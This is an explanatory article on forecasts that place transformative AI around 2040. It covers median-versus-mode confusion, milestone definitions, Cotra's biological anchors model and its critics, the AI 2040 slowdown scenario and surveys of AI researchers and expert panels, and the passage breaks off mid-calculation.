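# Forecasts that place transformative AI around 2040

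## What a forecast dated 2040 does and does not say

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Researchers, economists and forecasting groups publish estimates, called timelines, of when it will arrive. As of late 2026, a timeline is considered long if its central date is around 2040 or later, and short if it is before about 2032. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a timeline of ten to twenty years counted as short.

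In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together a forecaster from each camp: Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the nonprofit AI Futures Project. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Full automation is the point at which machines can do all human work, normally including physical work, whereas superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task.

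The two dates are thirteen years apart, but they refer to different events. Patel also compared the two men's forecasts for a single event, an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI improving AI) that would, before 2029, produce systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. They do disagree, but much less than one would think from the dates, and both thought even the lower figure was high enough to demand a serious plan.

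### Median, mode and tail

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over years. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the most likely year. The tail is the low probability spread across many distant years. In nearly all AI timelines, the probability climbs quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, because the event cannot happen in the past but could easily slip by decades. The mode therefore comes before the median.

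AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was December 2030. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and he left more than 10% for dates after 2050.

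Confusing the mode with the median has already produced misleading headlines. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model, The Guardian and several other newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's central estimate and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but the newspapers should have compared his medians, which went from 2028 to the end of 2030.

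A median date near 2040 can come with wide uncertainty. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2026 that his median was 2038 for AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His 80% range ran from three years to a hundred, and he said he could not rule out arrival within nine months. A late median for one event also doesn't rule out large advances before it. Erdil, whose forecast was 2040, expected that by the end of 2027 AI would beat any video game on the Steam store and steer robots through simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

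An invented case, which is nobody's model, makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to full automation arriving before 2029, by way of an intelligence explosion, and 80% to a slower path on which it arrives later. Let F(t) be the chance, on the slower path, that full automation has come by year t. From 2029 onwards the overall chance is

P(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × F(t)

The overall median is the year in which P(t) reaches 0.5. If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 on the slower path is 37.5%, the overall median is 2040, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. So a forecaster with a median of 2040 can also believe there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within about two years.

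The slower path alone has a later median, say 2045. The chance of arrival in 2040 itself is then only about 2%, because the cumulative probability of arrival on the slower path rises by 2.5 percentage points a year and that path has a weight of 80%. If 2029 comes without an explosion, the forecaster drops the 20% she had assigned to one, and her median jumps from 2040 to 2045, although she has learned nothing new about the slower path.

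If a colleague accepts her slower path in every detail but gives the explosion a 51% chance instead of 20%, his median falls before 2029. That is more than a decade earlier than hers, though they disagree on only one number. The dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo is somewhat similar. Erdil said their main difference was how much each believes in a software-only singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI doing AI research on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

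### Which event the date belongs to

Forecasters date several different events, and the names sound more alike than the events are.

| Event | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans |
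| TED-AI | AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation | Machines can do all human work |
| Explosive growth | World output grows many times faster than today; a common threshold is 30% a year |

AGI is the loosest of these terms in practice. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, which was already on sale, more or less qualified. The AI timelines researcher Ajeya Cotra disputed this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Because informed people disagree about whether AGI already exists, the definition cannot support a precise date.

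A stricter definition of AGI can make the forecast date much later. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports two medians from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. On 31 October 2022, the median was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040, twelve years later, for a strong one.

Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In the surveys of AI researchers run by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, some respondents dated HLMI and others dated the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The two events are nearly the same, except that one question was about tasks and the other about occupations, yet the median dates were more than 60 years apart. Perhaps the word "automation" led people to imagine machines actually replacing workers, although they were told to consider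 only what was feasible. Such a large gap between such similar questions is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

Other gaps reflect real differences between the events being forecast. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) asks how much output a sector would lose if all its human workers vanished. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%, even in farming, because machines such as tractors still need people to run them. In her terms, a sector reaches adequacy when machines can first produce anything by themselves, however badly, parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the humans, and supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. She applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

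Cotra expected adequacy in research within a couple of years of April 2026, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the same milestones to come later in production, because production needs robots, mining and electrical engineering as well as software. Two forecasters who agree about every step can therefore give very different dates if one is forecasting adequacy in research and the other supremacy in production. Cotra thinks that for people whose timelines are only a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median.

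### Computing power, algorithms and adoption

The forecast date of any such event depends on assumptions about computing power, algorithmic progress and adoption. Forecasters measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* puts the training of GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 67 times as much. How long such growth can last depends on money, chips and electricity.

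Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given capability with less computation. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better methods. If methods had improved enough between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to make each operation three times as effective (a figure chosen only for illustration), effective compute would have risen about 200-fold.

Many forecasts turn this quantity into a date by assuming a threshold and a growth rate. Suppose a milestone needs a million times the effective compute of the largest training runs of 2026, again an invented number. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers reach the milestone in six years, in 2032. If it grows threefold a year, they need about twelve and a half years, and the date is 2039. A forecaster can therefore move from a short timeline to a long one without changing their view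 of how capable an AI has to be.

The threshold is the harder number to estimate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a model built around the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. They first set that requirement using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The growth rate also depends on the milestones, because AI that speeds up AI research also speeds up algorithmic progress. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how strong that feedback is.

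Adoption is the spread of an available capability into actual use by firms, governments and people. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Forecasters of AGI or HLMI can leave adoption aside because those terms describe what machines are able to do. Forecasters of explosive growth or transformative AI have to account for it. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, so a system that nobody uses does not qualify, however capable it is.

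### A plan with 2040 in its title

Many published dates also depend on a political assumption. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Four months earlier, the same group had described what a deliberate slowdown might look like in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project had not pushed its forecast back by thirteen years since *AI 2027*, as the two titles might suggest. *AI 2040* is by its own description "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and its launch post gave 2030 as the year superintelligence would have arrived in the story if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

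The premise is that companies racing one another will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Companies continue to train more capable models, but only up to a capability limit that both governments raise together, and they publish their research. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, and those systems work on making their successors safe. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the transition over many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one.

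In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains why the scenario's delay lasts a decade and not a century. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse in the end. The scenario supposes that China might hide about 1.5% of its computing power, and the team calculates that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, so a small laboratory could eventually train a dangerous system, and inspection would no longer work. The length of the delay is therefore based on estimates of how long a deal could hold, not on how long superintelligence would take to invent if nobody held it back.

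Even in the plan, transformative AI arrives before 2040, while superintelligence is delayed until then. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the scenario, note that the economy still roughly doubles every year during its slowdown. By the standard of the industrial revolution, the transformation is well under way by the mid-2030s.

The main published complaint about the date came from a consultant whom the project had paid to criticise drafts, and who published the remaining objections at the launch. The consultant argued that *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations, and that readers cannot tell which parts the authors want and which they merely think likely. In the consultant's view, the title is the worst instance of this problem. Humanity hands a large share of control to AI in 2040 in the scenario, but the text doesn't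 make clear whether the authors consider that the best possible year, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. The consultant would have preferred a far slower handover and had advised removing every date after the deal, because the pace from that point should depend on how safety research goes and what citizens vote for.

The authors answer that a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. They also say that the deal is a recommendation but its effects are predictions, which does not make the later dates easier to interpret. Alexander, speaking only for himself, partly concedes the point. He writes that the intelligence explosion follows so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs of 2040 asked to take until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should let them.

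## Forecasts built from the computation needed to match the brain

Many of the forecast dates near 2040 derive from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Answering this requires comparing the computation needed for training with the amount a developer could buy in a given year.

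Past trends gave some guide to how much computation developers could buy, but nobody knew how much they would need to train transformative AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the requirement from biology, because the human brain is the one known example of general intelligence. She derived six estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

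### The six anchors

The three neural network anchors start from the speed of the brain, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed a transformative model would need about ten times as much, to allow for the crudeness of AI designs in 2020. A network that size would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Bigger networks need more training examples, and she estimated how many based on how existing models scale.

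That left the length of each example. Cotra's "effective horizon length" is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word this is about a second, and for running a company it could be months or years. The requirement is then a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × horizon length in seconds × number of examples

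Seconds here are subjective, so one second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, corresponds to a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and trains on roughly 10¹⁴ examples, each with a horizon of nearly nine hours (about 32,000 seconds).

She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Training on short examples, such as predicting text, might teach a model most of the concepts it needs, leaving little extra training for longer tasks. But a transformative model might need to learn new skills over months, as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over whole generations. She therefore split the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about half a minute, nine hours and one year.

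The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed and a horizon of years, but it replaces the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Cotra doubted it because she calculated that, if the anchor were right, a model that learned new video games about as well as a person would have cost only roughly $2 million to train, and nobody had built one.

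Cotra's lifetime anchor counts what one person's brain computes between birth and the age of 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra supposed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), for 10¹⁶ seconds. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

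| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime figure in the table is ten times the calculated value because Cotra excluded the lowest compute requirements before combining the anchors. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, had used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019. Cotra reasoned that if that much or a little more were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. She therefore gave no weight to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the weight on those up to 10²⁷. Even after this adjustment, the anchors' medians span a factor of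 ten trillion.

### From a requirement to a year

When a developer can meet the requirement depends partly on the price of computing, which Cotra expected to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected better methods to halve the requirement itself every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

The third trend is willingness to spend. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040, which she rounded to a doubling every two years. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which by her figures cost 1.7% and 3.6% of a year's GDP over their main years.

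The model's probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[ Rᵢ ÷ Aᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) × F(t) ]

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, Rᵢ is its uncertain requirement with 2020 methods, and Aᵢ(t) is the factor by which better methods have reduced that requirement by year t. S(t) is the largest training budget and F(t) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. P(t) is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the computation a developer can buy, after better methods have lowered the requirements.

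The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, shows how this produces a date. Cotra started from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. For this anchor she halved the requirement every two years from 2020, up to a thousandfold reduction. The table is calculated with each limit as a hard stop and an assumed GDP for the largest economy of $21 trillion in 2020, growing at 3% a year.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required (median) |
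|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 3.0 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $427 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3.0 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the developer's computation falls short of the requirement by a factor of 13 million. By 2040 the shortfall is only about sixfold, but methods have stopped improving by then and the budget reaches its ceiling soon afterwards, so the developer doesn't meet the requirement until just before 2044. The anchor then contributes half of its 30% weight to the total.

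The same arithmetic gives a date of around 2035 for the short-horizon anchor and around 2063 for the long-horizon one. So with Cotra's growth rates, changing one assumption about how AI learns moves the date by nearly three decades.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarises the full model's output as an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, later than the medium-horizon date because 35% of the weight is on larger computation requirements. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision.

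The model estimates when the computation will become affordable, but a developer would still have to build the system. Cotra thought the model's probabilities would be too high for the next few years, when data, testing or regulation could delay a project, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. For dates ten to fifty years ahead, she could not tell which error was larger, and she used the probabilities as a rough forecast of transformative AI itself.

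### How Cotra's own date moved

In August 2022, Cotra brought her median forward by ten years, to 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She also gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She named three main reasons for the change: a lower bar for what would count as transformative, a better chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. Part of the shift therefore came from an easier target. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later pointed out that she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

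Cotra also corrected her estimate of the price of computing. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament and reports that her figure for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cotra explained, in a passage Hadshar quotes, that she had used a chip that was being replaced, that large companies pay two or three times less than the rental price she had assumed, and that developers had learned to use more of their chips' capacity. In the worked example, this correction alone moves the date from 2044 to about 2040. Cotra partly offset it by lowering her probability of a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

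In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, then at Epoch, estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely at the time. Cotra's median was 13 years, or about 2036. Kokotajlo's was four years and Erdil's was 40. This event is narrower than transformative AI because remote jobs exclude physical work, so Cotra's 2036 is compatible with an unchanged median of 2040 for transformative AI.

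In the dialogue Cotra also said that her revision came mostly from a change in what kind of training she thought would be needed. In 2019 and 2020 she had thought that training might well need an intensive stage in which models learned how to learn. By 2023 she saw language models trained on short-horizon tasks, "plus tinkering", as the default route. In terms of the 2020 model, she had moved weight from the long-horizon anchor towards the short-horizon one. She kept a later date than Kokotajlo partly because models were still poor at picking up new tasks from a few examples, and because useful products had arrived about two years later than she had expected.

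Later still, Cotra gave a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone well short of what she meant by transformative AI in 2020. Her most recent published view, a set of milestones from April 2026, implies supremacy in AI research by about 2031. These dates are for stages of automation, so no single input to the 2020 model explains them.

### Two models built on the same plan

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that kept Cotra's comparison of required and available computation but dropped her assumption that algorithms and chips improve at rates fixed in advance. In his model, AI systems below the final threshold already do part of the research, so the remaining gap closes faster and faster.

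Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, that this change brought the median date for AGI forward from 2053 to 2043. He wrote at the time, in a passage collected in *Ajeya Cotra*, that Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 partly because Davidson's model had convinced her.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, also from 2023, uses neural scaling laws instead of biology to bound the computation needed for human-level performance on a transformative task. These laws are measured relationships between an AI model's prediction error and the computation used to train it. The rest of the approach resembles Cotra's model, with adjustable assumptions about investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

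*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the Direct Approach model's default settings gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. Those settings simply extended historical trends, and Epoch's staff did not offer the result as their overall view. Still, the model produced a date similar to those of the brain-based forecasts without using an estimate of the brain's computation. The growth trends that the models share must therefore explain much of why their forecasts fall in the 2030s and 2040s.

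### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the LessWrong forum and has argued for decades that advanced AI is dangerous, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". His first argument was that biological quantities do not constrain the path of AI. An engineer who finds a different way to produce intelligence may need vastly less computation than evolution used or a brain uses, or may run into problems unrelated to computation.

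In a passage collected in *Bio Anchors*, Alexander paraphrased him as predicting that, two years before the end of the world, someone will publish yet another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

Yudkowsky's second argument was that if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would have three decades to look for something better and would probably find it. A model that assumes steady algorithmic progress cannot account for such a discovery. Alexander compares this to aircraft, which engineers could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own, though according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

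Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that Cotra's forecast gives a rough latest date, because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force method. If that method would work by a certain year, a cleverer one could only bring the date forward.

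This answers Yudkowsky's second argument fairly well, since an upper bound allows for the discovery of a method that needs less computation. It is also a large concession, because an upper bound is evidence against confident predictions that AI is a century away but cannot justify a median. Both defenders used the model as if it could. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, a 2021 survey of forecasting methods, took from it a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055, and Cotra rounded the model's output to get her personal median.

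Doubts about the framework can also lead to later forecasts. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. In that case, he expected to roughly agree with Cotra. If not, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and his dates were much later.

So far, Yudkowsky seems to have been closer on the date and Cotra on the mechanism. In February 2026, Alexander concluded that no change of paradigm had occurred and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computation. Yudkowsky had in effect predicted that AI would come before 2050 either because existing methods succeeded early, which is what happened, or because new ones replaced them.

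### The 2020 inputs against the record

Alexander considers a median in the 2050s no longer plausible, and he traces the error to the growth rates. His figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Davidson's model against Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and against companies' plans. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox's figure was 10.7-fold, of which a factor of three came from better methods. (Cotra's long-run rates in the worked example are lower still, and multiply to about 2.6-fold.)

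Alexander says both forecasters came close on spending, which in 2020 meant foreseeing most of the data-centre boom. Cotra's starting level looks less certain than her growth rate. Epoch estimated in 2023 that the most expensive training run so far had cost less than a tenth of the $1 billion she expected for 2025. The tournament's superforecasters did worse, but their forecast was too low, with the $35 million they expected for 2024 already exceeded by 2023. Cotra's forecast was also too slow because of a smaller omission, as she did not allow for companies running their training for longer.

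Cotra's main error was in estimating algorithmic progress, and she had warned that she had spent less time on it than on any other main input. She relied chiefly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark but could not do so for a transformative model, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years.

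Measured progress has been faster than this argument predicted, although the argument was sensible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models that correspond to halving times of six to eight months. Alexander's explanation is that progress is slow on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, and much faster at the frontier.

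The three estimates do not all measure the same thing. Epoch's tracks the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, the quantity in Cotra's model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) starts from the prices users pay for a given benchmark score, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and finds a threefold gain a year. The third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. None of them shows how fast the computation required for a transformative model is falling, because nobody has measured that requirement.

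A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate of effective compute. The medium-horizon median is a hundred billion times the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it closes that gap in just under twenty years, around 2040, but if it grows 10.7-fold a year, it does so in about eleven years, in 2031. Crox replaced the original figures in the full Davidson model with Epoch's and got a similar answer, with AGI in 2030.

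Alexander concludes that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. That is true only if her limit on algorithmic progress is also removed. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed a thousandfold improvement in total. In the worked example, the requirement reaches that limit by 2040 anyway, so faster progress doesn't change the crossing date, which is just before 2044. Hadshar similarly found that changing the halving time barely affected the model's output, while changing the price of computing and the growth of spending affected it a great deal.

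The limit on how much methods could improve now looks much too low. At threefold a year, methods improved about 700-fold between 2020 and 2026, which is most of the improvement Cotra had expected by 2040.

Some critics had seen the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, and mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the evaluation group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had entered key rates as single fixed numbers, which made the output overconfident. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he used his own values and found that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. Cotra's original settings had given less than a 10% chance that it would arrive as early as the median date Alexander regarded as current in 2026.

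Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short- and long-horizon requirements differ by a factor of ten million. At Cotra's rates, developers would need nearly three decades to close that gap, but at 10.7-fold growth a year they would need about seven years and would reach even the evolution anchor by around 2037.

Growth on that scale could hardly last so long, however, because physical computation alone would have to rise about three-billionfold between 2020 and 2037. So a forecaster who uses this method and still arrives at 2040 has to expect growth in effective compute to slow well before then, and has to assume the requirement is high enough that developers have not already met it.

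## What surveys and expert panels forecast, and how their nearer forecasts turned out

Surveys and expert panels produce a date by asking many informed people the same questions and combining their answers, rather than by building a model. Respondents don't have to estimate how much computation transformative AI will need or how fast algorithms will improve. The best-known survey of AI researchers and a newer expert panel both give central dates close to 2050. Both have also asked about nearer events, and enough of those forecasts can now be checked to assess how accurate they were.

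### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, to the 2023 round. About 15% of them, 2,778 researchers, took part. The team paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views about the dangers of AI. A small bias remained because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to answer, and those who did expected human-level machines sooner. A representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

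The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the 2023 respondents, taken together, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continues undisrupted. For the full automation of labour, which is defined in terms of occupations instead of tasks, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

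Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, both 50% dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. The HLMI date had moved by only about one year between 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It is hard to put much trust in a forecast of an event decades away if two product releases can move it by more than a decade.

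The fourth survey took place in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. By then, at least one of the answers, about mathematics, was already out of date.

### How the wording and the arithmetic move the date

The survey team asked half the respondents how many years it would take until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the other half how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. If respondents had settled beliefs, the two sets of answers would roughly agree. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw 2023 answers for HLMI are far apart.

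| Event | Median wait until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The median respondent asked for a year put the 50% point for HLMI in 2043, 20 years away. The median respondent asked for a probability gave 30% for 2043 and didn't reach 50% until 2063, so changing the form of the question moved the 50% point by two decades. The form of the question also affected forecasts for ordinary jobs. For the work of a retail salesperson, respondents asked for a probability gave a median of 50% for 2043, but about 85% of those asked for the year of the 50% point chose 2043 or earlier.

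Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts the forecast even more, making it 50 years later among respondents who named a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the two answers incoherent together. Respondents would have to expect AI that does everything better than people, then several generations in which the world barely uses it, even while AI does the AI research. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, since both questions were only about feasibility.

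To turn thousands of answers into one date, Grace and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. This gives that person's probability for every year, Fᵢ(t). They then average the N respondents' probabilities year by year:

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) ÷ N

The published date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%. Averaging the years instead would not give a useful date, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

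But an average of probabilities can describe a view that almost nobody holds. If four in ten researchers give a milestone a 95% chance of arriving by some year and the other six give it 5%, the average is 41%, while the median is 5%. Adamczewski found a similar split in forecasts of full automation by 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty.

He also objected to the type of curve, which has two adjustable numbers and so cannot pass exactly through three points. In one bad case it turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%. Replacing the curve barely changed the overall result, but other choices changed it a lot. When he pooled tasks with occupations and used the median probability for each year instead of the average, the forecast became 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

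Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better choice, so there is no strong reason to prefer 2073 to 2047. Still, quoting 2047 means choosing the wording that gives the earlier date, as he found most coverage did. The respondents also disagreed widely. In his pooled figures, a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. AI Impacts itself treats the dates as rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable.

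### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing group of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers for forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and the public. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute said it wanted to know what these groups believe about AI and why.

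The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post describes a different standard, which is to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

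The panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, not when it would exist. They gave the probability of this agreement before 2100, and the year in which they expected it if it happened at all. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

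The dates are therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. To get the overall chance by year t, one multiplies by 0.8:

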